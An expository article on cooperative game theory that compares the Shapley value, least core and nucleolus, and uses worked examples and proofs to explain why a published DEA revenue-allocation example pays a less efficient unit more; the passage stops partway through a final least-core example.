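# Why the Shapley Value Can Pay a Less Efficient Member More: Contribution, Coalition Composition and Stability

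## Dividing a joint gain: games, coalitions and three rules

Cooperative game theory studies how people, firms, towns, political parties or the departments of one company might divide what they earn together. It assumes that we know what every group of them could earn by itself, and it uses those figures to derive a payment for each member. Non-cooperative theory, the other branch of game theory, follows the moves of individuals, and its predictions can depend on details such as who makes the first offer. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, presents the cooperative approach as an attempt to reach conclusions that do not depend on such details.

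Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value, one of the field's most used rules, in 1953. It pays each member the average of what it adds to every group it could join, and Serrano sums up its appeal as the idea that those who contribute more to their groups should get more. The rule therefore looks odd in a published revenue-sharing example, where it pays a production unit more than another unit that makes the same output from less of every input. Whether this is a fault in the rule depends on what "contribute" means, which the theory defines exactly. Two other rules, the least core and the nucleolus, do not directly use contribution but start from how well or badly each group does out of the division.

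### Worth and marginal contribution

A cooperative game consists of a set N of players, called the grand coalition, and a number v(S) for every group, or coalition, S of them. This number is the coalition's worth, the amount it can secure by itself. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, read v(S) as what the members can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He attached two conditions. The members must have some kind of money that they can pass freely among themselves, so that a single number can describe the whole coalition. Outsiders must also lose almost nothing by carrying out their threats. Otherwise v(S) would be too low, since it would reflect attacks that nobody would carry out.

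Three players are enough to show all the rules at work. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, use a game with these worths, where v(12) is short for the worth of the coalition {1,2}:

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0

v(12) = 20, v(13) = 30, v(23) = 40

v(N) = 42

No player earns anything alone, but any two earn something together. Players 2 and 3 earn more than any other pair, and all three players together earn only slightly more than those two.

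A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when the player joins. Player 1 adds 0 alone, 20 when joining player 2, 30 when joining player 3, and 2 when joining players 2 and 3 together. None of these four numbers is obviously *the* contribution of player 1, so a rule that divides the gain according to contribution has to combine them somehow.

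The game is superadditive, which means that two coalitions with no member in common earn at least as much together as they do separately: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). For example, players 2 and 3 earn 40 as a pair and player 1 earns 0 alone, while all three together earn 42. This property matters because every rule discussed here divides v(N). Without it, as Serrano points out, some other grouping of the players might earn more in total, and dividing v(N) would then waste the difference.

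Convexity, a stronger property than superadditivity, requires a player to add at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. This game is not convex, because player 1 adds 30 to player 3 alone but only 2 to players 2 and 3 together.

### The Shapley value

Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, explains the rule with players who enter a room one by one. Each newcomer collects exactly what it adds to the people already inside. A single order of arrival would be arbitrary, since in this game whoever comes first collects nothing, so the rule takes all the orders as equally likely and averages. Three players can arrive in six orders:

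| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 20 | 22 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 14 | 19 |

The Shapley value is therefore (9, 14, 19). Every row adds up to 42 because the intermediate terms cancel. In the first row, for example, player 1 collects v(1), player 2 collects v(12) − v(1), and player 3 collects v(N) − v(12), which sum to v(N). Since each row divides the whole gain, so does the average.

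With more players the table soon becomes unmanageable (ten players can arrive in more than three million orders), but many of its entries repeat. What a newcomer adds depends on who is in the room and not on the order in which they came. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula for the payment to player i:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, where s is the number of players in S and n is the number in the game. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i. Grabisch (2021) shows in *Cooperative Game Theory* that the members of S can arrive in s! orders before player i and the remaining players in (n − s − 1)! orders afterwards, out of n! orders in total. For player 1 the weights are 1/3 on the empty coalition, 1/6 on {2}, 1/6 on {3} and 1/3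 on {2,3}, so the payment is 0 + 20/6 + 30/6 + 2/3 = 9. Grabisch also gives an interpretation that makes the weights easier to remember, in which the size of the coalition is drawn first, with every size equally likely, and then a coalition of that size is drawn at random.

Shapley's 1953 argument for the rule began with conditions that a fair division ought to meet, and the usual modern list has four. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to v(N). Symmetry requires equal pay for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null player condition gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are combined by adding the two worths of each coalition, each player's pay in the combined game equals the sum of its pay in the separate games. Shapley proved that exactly one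 rule meets all four conditions in every game, and that rule pays each player the average of its marginal contributions. Serrano finds this surprising because none of the conditions, except perhaps the one about null players, suggests marginal contributions.

The proof is short enough to run on the example. It builds the game out of simpler ones, called unanimity games, in which a fixed team produces a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The three-player game is the sum of four such pieces:

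- a team {1,2} that produces 20
- a team {1,3} that produces 30
- a team {2,3} that produces 40
- a team {1,2,3} that produces −48

The last piece is a correction of −48. When all three players are present, so are all three pairs, whose worths add up to 90, but the grand coalition earns only 42. The conditions now determine each player's payoff. In each piece, players outside the team are null and get nothing, while the team's members are interchangeable and split its worth equally. By additivity, each player's payoff is the sum of their shares across the pieces. Player 1 gets 10 + 15 − 16 = 9, player 2 gets 10 + 20 − 16 = 14, and player 3 gets 15 + 20 − 16 = 19.

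In this second calculation, the two partners in each pair split its worth equally, and all three players each bear 16 of the correction of 48, however much their own pairs produce. The calculation relies heavily on additivity, which allows each piece to be settled separately. Serrano regards additivity as the condition with the least moral content of the four, a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple.

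### Satisfaction and the core

The other approach is based on what coalitions receive. If x is a division of v(N), then x(S) is the total it pays to the members of S. The satisfaction of S is x(S) − v(S), the amount by which its members together receive more than they could obtain without the other players. A negative satisfaction is a shortfall. Most of the literature calls this quantity the excess, but its sign varies. Iñarra and colleagues define it as here, while Grabisch uses v(S) − x(S), which measures dissatisfaction.

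The core is the set of all divisions in which no coalition has negative satisfaction, so none could do better by leaving. Serrano traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 of the "final settlements" of an economy, and its form in game theory to Donald Gillies in 1959.

In the running example the core is empty. For every pair to be content, players 1 and 2 would need at least 20 between them, players 1 and 3 at least 30, and players 2 and 3 at least 40, which adds up to 90. Each player appears in two pairs, so the payments to the three pairs add up to twice the total payment of 42, or 84. However the players divide the 42, the satisfactions of the three pairs must add up to 84 − 90 = −6, so at least one pair must fall short.

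Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 proved a general result of this kind, which Grabisch explains in terms of time. Suppose each player has one unit of time and spreads it over several coalitions, with all the members of a coalition giving it the same share. The core is empty exactly when some such timetable earns more than v(N). A set of coalitions is called balanced if it can fill every player's time exactly, with each coalition getting some. The three pairs are balanced, because every player can spend half its time in each of its two pairs. Working half the time, the pairs would earn 10, 15 and 20, or 45 in all, which is 3 more than the grand coalition earns. Had v(N) been 45, the core would have contained exactly one division, (5, 15, 25).

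Superadditivity does not guarantee a non-empty core. It compares the grand coalition only with groups that can exist at the same time, and the three pairs cannot, because they share members. Serrano describes an empty core as "strong instability", which the example illustrates. Suppose the three players agree on (4, 14, 24). Players 2 and 3 have 38 between them but could make 40 on their own, so they leave and take 15 and 25. Player 1, who now has nothing, offers to form a pair with player 2 and give player 2 16 of the 20 they would make. Player 3 would then be left out, but can win player 2 back by offering 17 of their 40. Player 1 can then offer player 3 24 of the 30 that they would make together, and the offers can continue without end.

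The Shapley value can lie outside the core even when the core is not empty. In Grabisch's example, two people each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a pair is worth 1. The only division in the core gives everything to the owner of the left-hand glove, but the Shapley value gives that owner 2/3 and each of the other two 1/6. In convex games, the Shapley value always lies in the core.

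### The least core and the nucleolus

When no division satisfies every coalition, a natural way to find the closest ones is to lower the minimum each coalition other than N must receive by the same amount. The ε-core is the set of divisions that give every such coalition S at least v(S) − ε instead of v(S). *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes the least core as the intersection of all nonempty ε-cores. Equivalently, the least core is the set of divisions that make the lowest satisfaction of any coalition as high as possible. The definition also applies when a game has a core, and ε can then be negative, which raises the minimum as far as some division can still meet it.

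In the example, the three pairs share a total satisfaction of −6, so the worst-off pair cannot do better than −2. It reaches −2 only if all three pairs stand at exactly −2, which means

x₁ + x₂ = 18, x₁ + x₃ = 28, x₂ + x₃ = 38.

These equations have one solution, (4, 14, 24). Each single player has positive satisfaction at this division, so no coalition has lower satisfaction than the pairs, and the least core contains only this division.

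That is unusual, because many divisions often share the same best possible minimum, and a further rule has to choose among them. Schmeidler (1969) supplied that rule in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*. It lists the satisfactions of all the coalitions under each division from lowest to highest, then compares two divisions by their first entries. If those are equal, it compares the second entries, and so on. The division with the higher entry at the first difference ranks higher, and the nucleolus is the division that no other outranks. Iñarra and colleagues liken it to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off, applied to a society whose members are coalitions.

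We can find the nucleolus of the example by improving on an equal split. Under (14, 14, 14) the ordered list is −12, −2, 8, 14, 14, 14. The lowest entry belongs to {2,3}, which could make 40 but gets 28. To give this pair more, we must take something from player 1. Moving 10 from player 1 to player 2 raises the entry for {2,3} to −2 but lowers the entry for {1,3} to −12, so the lowest entry is no better and the rest of the list is worse. Moving the 10 to player 3 instead gives (4, 14, 24), with the list −2, −2, −2, 4, 14, 24. This is the only division in the least core, so it is the nucleolus.

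The later steps of Schmeidler's rule don't change the result in this game. Grabisch works through another three-player game in which they matter. Each player is worth 4 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 8, 12 and 16, and the grand coalition is worth 24. The worths of player 1 and the pair {2,3} add up to 20, which leaves 4 of the 24, so the minimum satisfaction is highest when each of those coalitions gets 2 more than its worth. Player 1 therefore gets 6 and the other two share 18. Any split that pays player 3 between 8 and 12 keeps the minimum satisfaction at 2, so all these divisions belong to the least core. The next step raises the lowest satisfaction among the coalitions whose satisfaction can still change. The lowest are those of player 2 alone and the pair {1,3}. Raising one lowers the other, so the best division makes both equal to 4, with player 2 getting 8 and player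 3 getting 10. The nucleolus is therefore (6, 8, 10).

Every superadditive game has exactly one nucleolus, which pays each player at least what that player could earn alone. If the core is not empty, the nucleolus lies in it. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977), in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*, add that the nucleolus of every superadditive game lies in the least core.

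### The two divisions side by side

The Shapley value and the nucleolus divide the same 42 differently, and each coalition's satisfaction shows who feels the difference:

| Coalition | Worth | Satisfaction under the Shapley value (9, 14, 19) | Satisfaction under the nucleolus (4, 14, 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| {2} | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| {3} | 0 | 19 | 24 |
| {1,2} | 20 | 3 | −2 |
| {1,3} | 30 | −2 | −2 |
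| {2,3} | 40 | −7 | −2 |

Under the Shapley value, players 2 and 3 together get 7 less than they could earn as a pair, while players 1 and 2 get 3 more than they could. Under the nucleolus, every pair gets 2 less than it could earn. The nucleolus differs from the Shapley value only by moving 5 units from player 1 to player 3. Player 2 gets 14 under both rules, and both give player 3 the most and player 1 the least.

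A theorem Elon Kohlberg proved in 1971 explains why (9, 14, 19) is not the nucleolus. Iñarra and colleagues derive a simple check from it: at the nucleolus, every player must belong to at least one of the coalitions with the lowest satisfaction and be outside at least one other. Under the Shapley value, only {2,3} has the lowest satisfaction. Player 1 is outside that pair and can give it money without reducing the lowest satisfaction. At (4, 14, 24), all three pairs have the lowest satisfaction, so any payment that helps one of them hurts another.

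Player 1 gets 9 under the Shapley value because that is what player 1 adds on average. Under the nucleolus, player 1 gets 4, because a payoff of 9 would leave the pair {2,3} worse off than any coalition needs to be. A player's efficiency affects either result only by changing the worths of coalitions. This leaves open whether a more efficient player always gets more under either rule.

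## A published case in which the less efficient unit is paid more

It does not, at least under the Shapley value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Common revenue allocation in DMUs with two stages based on DEA cross-efficiency*, give an example with seven organisations that each work in two stages. The first stage turns raw inputs into an intermediate product, and the second stage turns that product into final output. Each stage of each organisation counts as a separate unit, so 14 units share a revenue of 100. Two of the first-stage units, unit 2 and unit 7, make the same amount of the intermediate product:

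| | Unit 2 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 40 | 47 |
| Input 2 | 12 | 45 |
| Input 3 | 33 | 50 |
| Output | 49 | 49 |
| Average efficiency score | about 0.90 | about 0.58 |
| Payment under the Shapley value | 9.26 | 10.03 |

Unit 7 needs more of every input than unit 2, including almost four times as much of the second input, and its efficiency score is much lower. The Shapley value still gives it 0.77 more than unit 2. The players' inputs and outputs affect the Shapley value only through the efficiency scores, which determine what each coalition is worth.

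### Efficiency under the most favourable weights

Unit 2 is more efficient than unit 7 because it makes the same output from less of every input. Most comparisons are harder because one workshop may need fewer workers and another fewer machines, and we cannot tell which wastes more without prices for the two inputs.

Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, faced this problem with public programmes. In their example, a school programme's outputs include arithmetic scores, attitudes in psychological tests, and physical skills such as treading water, none of which has a market price. They called each school or other body under comparison a decision-making unit (DMU). Their method, data envelopment analysis (DEA), needs no prices because it finds, for each unit, the weights that make that unit look best.

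Suppose unit o has inputs x₁, x₂, … and outputs y₁, y₂, …. Its efficiency is the highest possible value of

(u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ + …) / (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …),

where the weights u and v cannot be negative, and where the same weights must not give any unit in the comparison a ratio above 1. The second condition gives the score its meaning. If a unit cannot reach 1 even under what Charnes and colleagues call "the most favorable weighting", then some other unit, or a combination of them, does better however we value the inputs and outputs. The ratio looks awkward to maximise, but they showed that an ordinary linear program gives the same answer.

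Three imaginary workshops show how this works. They all make the same number of chairs a day:

- A uses 2 workers and 6 machines.
- B uses 6 workers and 2 machines.
- C uses 4 workers and 8 machines.

A scores 1 if only workers count and B scores 1 if only machines count, so DEA rates both as fully efficient. C scores highest when workers and machines are weighted equally. A and B then each use 8 units of input and C uses 12, so C scores 8/12, or 0.67. C cannot score 1 under any weights, because A makes the same number of chairs with fewer workers and fewer machines.

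### Scoring each unit with the others' weights

A unit can earn a perfect DEA score by being very good on one input, because DEA lets it give the rest little or no weight. Cross-efficiency corrects for this by applying the weights that suit one unit, the evaluator, to all the others. Doyle and Green (1994), in *Efficiency and cross-efficiency in DEA*, call this peer-appraisal, in contrast to the self-appraisal of ordinary DEA.

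With weights on workers alone for A, weights on machines alone for B, and equal weights for C, the workshops' scores are:

| Weights that suit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Each row uses one workshop's weights, and each column holds the scores one workshop receives. Analysts usually summarize a unit's efficiency by averaging its column. Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano (2022), in *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR*, note that this average can include or exclude the unit's own score, which is on the diagonal. Without the diagonal scores, A and B each average 0.67 and C averages 0.38.

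A scores 1 whether all the weight is on workers or workers and machines count equally, but B's score under A's weights is 0.33 in the first case and 1 in the second. Analysts therefore add a rule for choosing among a unit's best weights. The table uses an aggressive rule, which picks the weights that give the other units the lowest scores, while a benevolent rule picks those that give them the highest. In one set of real projects that Bolós and colleagues analyse, the first project's average score ranges from 0.68 to 0.75 depending on the rule.

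*The common revenue allocation based on modified Shapley value and DEA cross-efficiency* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two rules. This companion paper, with three of the same authors, sorts similar units into groups and treats the members of each group as allies. Each unit's weights must first keep its own score as high as possible, and then raise its allies' scores and lower the other units' scores.

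None of these rules could put unit 7 ahead of unit 2. The two units make the same output, so their scores under the same weights differ only because of their inputs. Unit 7 uses 1.175 times as much of the first input as unit 2, 3.75 times as much of the second and about 1.5 times as much of the third. Its total weighted input is therefore between 1.175 and 3.75 times unit 2's under any weights, and its score is between 27% and 85% of the score unit 2 gets from the same evaluator. The published average scores are 0.58 for unit 7 and 0.90 for unit 2, a ratio of about 64%.

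### From scores to a game

Wang and colleagues turn the scores into a cooperative game to share out the revenue. For each member of a coalition, they take the best score it gets from any other member. They add these scores to get the coalition's worth, then scale all the worths so that the grand coalition is worth 100, the revenue to be shared.

In the workshop example, A and B make a poor pair. A gets 0.33 from B, and B gets 0.33 from A, for a total of 0.67. A and C together have 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50, and B and C have 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25. When all three join, A and B each get 1.00 from C, and C gets 0.50 from A, its better evaluator, so the total is 2.50. To make that total 100 we multiply everything by 40:

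| Coalition | Sum of best scores | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| {A,B} | 0.67 | 26.7 |
| {A,C} | 1.50 | 60 |
| {B,C} | 1.25 | 50 |
| {A,B,C} | 2.50 | 100 |

A new member adds its own best score to the coalition's worth and may also improve the scores of some existing members. It can never lower anyone's score, because each member keeps the best one available.

A lone unit has no other coalition member to score it, so Wang and colleagues set its worth at the lowest score it gets from any other player in the game. In the workshop example, this is 0.33 for A and B and 0.25 for C, before scaling. The result depends on who the other players are, which differs between the paper's two procedures.

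Under direct allocation, all 14 units share the revenue in a single game, which has 16,383 possible coalitions. To score units from both stages against one another, the paper extends each unit's list of inputs and outputs to cover the original inputs, the intermediate product and the final outputs. First-stage and second-stage units still make different things, so a unit scores 0 under weights chosen for the other stage. Each unit's lowest score is therefore 0, and so is its value on its own.

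Under secondary allocation, the revenue first goes to the two stages, and the seven units of each stage then divide their stage's share in a separate game. All the evaluators in that game do the same kind of work. A lone unit is worth the lowest score it gets from the other six, which is normally above 0.

Setting a lone unit's worth at its lowest score also keeps the game superadditive. A unit that joins others gets at least the lowest score it could get from anyone, and merging two coalitions never lowers their members' best scores. The companion paper by Wang and colleagues gives a lone unit a worth of 1 instead, so its game is not superadditive, although the paper presents a proof that it is. In its own five-unit example, units 1 and 2 are worth a total of 2 when each is alone, but 0.89 + 0.46 = 1.35 as a pair.

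In these games, v(S) is a sum of ratings, not an amount that the coalition could secure by itself. The calculation does not show that A and C could earn 60 on their own, and the companion paper treats the revenue as an outside sum that plays no part in production. A negative satisfaction therefore means that a group gets less than the sum of its ratings. This shortfall would give the group a reason to leave if its members could earn the difference elsewhere, but it does not do so by itself.

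Standard games can be built from the same sort of data. *Two-stage network data envelopment analysis production games* (Zhang, Yang and Gui, 2024) defines a coalition's worth as the largest revenue that its members could earn by pooling their resources or sharing their technology. These games always have a non-empty core.

### What each rule pays

Under direct allocation, Wang and colleagues report these payments to the two units:

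| Rule | Unit 2 | Unit 7 | Unit 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 9.26 | 10.03 | −0.77 |
| Least core | 10.72 | 8.13 | 2.59 |
| Nucleolus | 10.68 | 9.24 | 1.44 |

An equal split among the 14 units would give each of them 7.14, and all three rules give both units more than that. The Shapley value gives unit 7 about 8% more than unit 2, while the nucleolus gives unit 2 about 16% more than unit 7.

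The least core must contain more than one division here, because the nucleolus lies in it and the published least-core payments differ from the nucleolus. The table shows only one of these divisions, so Unit 2's lead of 2.59 may partly reflect which one the calculation returned. The nucleolus is unique, so the lead of 1.44 under it does not depend on which division is returned.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Shapley value itself, which they say reflects only what a unit contributes, not how satisfied the other participants are, and is sensitive to the mix of members in the alliance. For this purpose they prefer the nucleolus, which accounts for satisfaction.

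This is true of the Shapley value but does not explain why the difference favours unit 7. A rule based only on contributions would give unit 2 more if unit 2 contributed more. Because the Shapley value is the average contribution, unit 7 must add more to coalitions on average than unit 2, even though every evaluator gives it a lower score. This is possible because a unit's contribution also includes the better scores it gives to others. Sensitivity to the mix of members does not distinguish the rules very well either, since the nucleolus is calculated from the same coalition worths and can also change when the members do.

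### How much the example can show

The seven organisations are fictional, and Wang and colleagues generated their data at random to illustrate the method. The description is slightly inconsistent, since the units have two inputs in the text but three in the data table. Even with invented data, the game disproves the claim that the Shapley value always pays a more efficient unit at least as much as a less efficient one, because a single counterexample is enough.

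The example is much weaker evidence of how often such reversals happen or how large they tend to be. It contains one small reversal between two units, in one random draw, under one way of turning efficiency scores into coalition worths. A different rule for choosing the weights could change the scores units give one another, and therefore the payments, even though unit 2 would still score higher than unit 7 with every evaluator.

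The paper also has an application to 17 bank branches, but it reports only their payments under the nucleolus, so we cannot tell whether the Shapley value would have paid a less efficient branch more than a more efficient one. The article on production games by Zhang and colleagues also has an application to 17 branches, of the China Construction Bank in Anhui Province. It divides the revenue using the nucleolus and the Owen set, so it does not provide the Shapley payments either.

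The companion paper comes closer, because it uses real data and compares two branches of which one is clearly less efficient. Wang and colleagues divide 29 million yuan among 18 branches of a city bank in Sichuan. Branch 14 has more staff, more fixed assets and higher operating costs than branch 15, and it brings in less in deposits, loans and income:

| | Branch 14 | Branch 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 47 | 39 |
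| Fixed assets (10,000 yuan) | 2,248 | 1,571 |
| Operating costs (10,000 yuan) | 670 | 362 |
| Deposits (10,000 yuan) | 70,555 | 99,143 |
| Loans (10,000 yuan) | 65,110 | 66,736 |
| Income (10,000 yuan) | 2,205 | 5,271 |
| Payment (million yuan) | 0.93 | 2.29 |

Here the more efficient branch gets almost two and a half times as much. However, the rule is a modified Shapley value. For each coalition, it divides the newcomer's own best score by a number that grows when the newcomer improves the scores of existing members. A branch therefore gets less if it helps others score better, whereas the ordinary Shapley value would count that improvement as part of the branch's contribution.

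The scores in the companion paper are detailed enough to calculate the ordinary Shapley value for the same two branches. If a coalition's worth is again the sum of its members' best scores, and a lone branch is worth 0 as in direct allocation, branch 15 gets about 6.5 out of every 100 and branch 14 about 4.8, compared with 7.9 and 3.2 under the modified rule. The ordinary rule narrows the gap but still gives branch 15 more.

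## Being more efficient and being worth more to a coalition

Wang and colleagues write that the larger payment to unit 7 "goes against our intuitive expectations". They do not set out the argument behind this reaction, but a plausible version has four steps:

1. Unit 2 dominates unit 7.
2. A fair rule never pays a member more than another member who dominates it.
3. The Shapley value pays unit 7 more than unit 2.
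4. So the Shapley value is unfair.

Step 3 is the published result, and step 4 follows from the other three as long as "dominates" means the same thing throughout. In step 1 it means input-output dominance, where one unit makes at least as much of every output as the other, uses no more of any input, and does strictly better on at least one input or output. Unit 2 easily meets this definition. Step 2, however, is about division rules, and the rules discussed here use only the worths of the coalitions. If a careful unit and a wasteful one add the same amount to every coalition, a rule that treats equals equally has to pay them the same. Step 2 is therefore a reasonable demand on a rule only if dominance is defined by the worths alone.

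### Desirability

Voting theory supplied one in the 1950s. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2017), in *Coalitional desirability and the equal division value*, trace it to John Isbell's work of 1958 on games in which every coalition either wins or loses. In such a game, voter i is at least as desirable as voter j if every winning coalition that includes j still wins when i takes j's place. Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, extended the idea to all cooperative games. Player i is at least as desirable as player j if

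v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither of them.

Any group that adds one of the two members would then do at least as well by choosing i over the other. If some group would do strictly better with i, then i is strictly more desirable.

*Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024) illustrates the comparison with a legislature of three parties. Each party has two seats in the lower house. In the upper house, parties 1 and 3 have two seats each and party 2 has one. A bill needs four votes in each house. Parties 1 and 3 can pass a law together, while party 2 and either of the others can get a bill through the lower house only. No party can pass anything alone, but party 3 achieves more with party 1 than with party 2, so party 1 is strictly more desirable than party 2.

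Party 1 also has more seats than party 2. Maschler and Peleg point out that when a coalition wins by reaching a fixed number of votes, a player with more votes is always at least as desirable as a player with fewer. But the extra votes may make no difference. If three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats and a majority requires 51, any two of them can win together and none can win alone, so all three are equally desirable.

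In production, using less of an input can also mean bringing less of it to a partnership. Suppose bakery A makes 100 loaves from 10 sacks of flour, and bakery B makes 100 loaves from 15 sacks. A dominates B in the input-output sense. A third baker, C, has no flour but knows how to make 12 loaves from each sack. C can make 120 loaves with A's flour and 180 with B's. A and B are worth the same alone, but B is worth more in a partnership with C, so the less efficient bakery is strictly more desirable. It would be strange to call a rule unfair for paying B more, since B brings 50% more flour.

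Step 2 is therefore a poor general principle if "dominates" refers to inputs and outputs. It is much harder to reject if "dominates" refers to desirability, because a player who is at least as useful as another to every possible group has a strong claim to at least as much pay. But step 1 would then mean that unit 2 is at least as desirable as unit 7, which the production data do not establish.

### The difference between two Shapley payments

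The Shapley value satisfies the desirability version of step 2 in every game. The proof comes from subtracting one player's payment from another's. Write w(s) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n! for the weight that the Shapley formula gives to joining a coalition of s players, and take any coalition S that contains neither i nor j. Player i can join S itself, or S together with j. These two contributions enter i's payment as

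w(s) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + w(s + 1) × [v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {j})].

Player j's payment contains the same expression with i and j exchanged. When we subtract, v(S) and v(S ∪ {i,j}) cancel and leave

[w(s) + w(s + 1)] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})].

The two weights add up to s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!. There are (n − 2)!/[s!(n − s − 2)!] coalitions of size s without i and j, so all the coalitions of one size have a combined weight of 1/(n − 1), whatever the size. Let Aₛ be the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the coalitions of size s that contain neither player. Then

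φᵢ − φⱼ = (A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₙ₋₂) / (n − 1).

The difference in pay is the mean of these averages over the n − 1 possible sizes. Driessen and Radzik's *Socially acceptable values for cooperative tu games* gives a more general form of the identity that covers a family of rules.

In the three-player game with pairs worth 20, 30 and 40, players 1 and 3 are each worth 0 alone, a difference of 0. With player 2, player 3 makes a pair worth 40 and player 1 makes a pair worth 20, a difference of 20. The mean of these two differences is 10, which is the gap between player 3's payment of 19 and player 1's payment of 9. For the bakeries, the differences are 0 and 60, so B receives 30 more loaves than A. The worth of the grand coalition cancels out because it contains both players, so it changes the total to be shared but not the gap between any two players' payments.

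If i is at least as desirable as j, none of the differences in the identity is negative, so i gets at least as much as j. If i is strictly more desirable, at least one difference is positive, so i gets more than j. Maschler and Peleg mention this result in passing as easy to see.

Another proof, which *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) uses for a variant of the rule, does not need weights. It pairs each order of arrival with the order in which i and j swap places. If i arrives before j in the original order, i joins the same group that j joins in the swapped order, and adds at least as much. If i arrives after j, i joins a group that includes j, while in the swapped order j joins the same group with i in place of j. Both arrivals produce the same larger group, but the group with j is worth no more than the group with i, so i again adds at least as much.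 Because this holds for every order, i's average contribution is at least as large as j's.

Respecting desirability is a weak requirement that even an equal split of v(N) meets, because nobody then gets less than anyone else. Driessen and Radzik identify which rules meet it among those that share three of the Shapley value's properties: they pay out exactly v(N), treat players symmetrically, and are linear (additive and unaffected by the unit of money). Each of these rules is equivalent to multiplying the worth of every coalition of size k by a constant bₖ, leaving v(N) unchanged, and taking the Shapley value of the result. The rule respects desirability in every game exactly when none of the constants is negative. The constants are all 1 for the Shapley value, and all 0 except the last for the equal split. The Shapley value also always pays a strictly more desirable player more, which the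 equal split does not.

Béal and colleagues consider a requirement that applies to groups as well as single players. If one group adds at least as much as another to every coalition outside both, its members should together get at least as much. They prove that with three or more players, no rule that pays out exactly v(N) can meet this requirement in every game. For example, suppose three interchangeable players are worth 2 each alone, 1 as any pair and 3 all together. Interchangeable players must get equal pay under the requirement, so each gets 1. But each player alone is worth more than the other two as a pair, so each should also get at least as much as the other two get together, which is 2.

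### The same result for the nucleolus

The nucleolus needs a separate proof because it is not an average of contributions. Suppose that i is at least as desirable as j, but the nucleolus pays i less than j by an amount d. If i replaces j in any coalition that contains j but not i, the new coalition is worth at least as much and its members get d less in total, so its satisfaction is lower by at least d.

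Let m be the lowest satisfaction among coalitions that contain i but not j. The lowest satisfaction among coalitions that contain j but not i must be at least m + d, since otherwise replacing j with i would produce a coalition with satisfaction below m.

If we move d/2 from j to i, the satisfaction of coalitions that contain both players or neither doesn't change. Coalitions that contain i but not j gain d/2, so the lowest satisfaction among them rises from m to m + d/2. Coalitions that contain j but not i lose d/2, but they started at m + d or higher, so they end at m + d/2 or higher. Every affected coalition now has a satisfaction above m, and at least one of them was at m before. When we list all the satisfactions from lowest to highest, the new list is therefore higher at the first place where the two lists differ. This contradicts the assumption that the original division was the nucleolus,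 so the nucleolus can never pay a more desirable player less.

Maschler and Peleg proved this for a set of divisions called the kernel in 1966, three years before Schmeidler published the nucleolus. In a kernel division, for every pair of players i and j, the lowest satisfaction among coalitions with i but not j equals the lowest among coalitions with j but not i. Iñarra and colleagues show that the nucleolus is always in the kernel, so the result also holds for the nucleolus.

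However, the nucleolus need not pay a strictly more desirable player more. In an example from Maschler and Peleg, the pairs {1,2} and {1,3} are worth 1, all three players together are worth 3, and every other coalition is worth 0. Player 1 is strictly more desirable than the others because either of them can form a pair worth 1 with player 1, but the pair {2,3} is worth 0. The nucleolus pays each player 1. At this equal split, each lone player has a satisfaction of 1, the lowest in the game, and paying player 1 more would reduce another player's satisfaction below 1. The Shapley value pays player 1 about 1.33 and the others about 0.83 each.

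### A division in the least core that breaks the rule

Because only the lowest satisfaction matters for the least core, some of its divisions can pay a more desirable player less. Four players in two separate pairs are enough for an example:

- Player 1 is worth 0.2 alone and player 2 is worth 0. Together they are worth 1.
- Players 3 and 4 are worth 0 each alone, and together they are worth 1.
- Any other coalition is worth the sum of what its members from each pair are worth.

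Player 1 is strictly more desirable than player 2, because any group drawn from players 3 and 4 would earn 0.2 more with player 1 than with player 2. The grand coalition is worth 2 and the two pairs are worth 1 each, so one pair can get more than its worth only if the other gets less. The lowest satisfaction therefore cannot exceed 0. It equals 0 if the division gives each pair 1, player 1 at least 0.2, and every other player at least 0.

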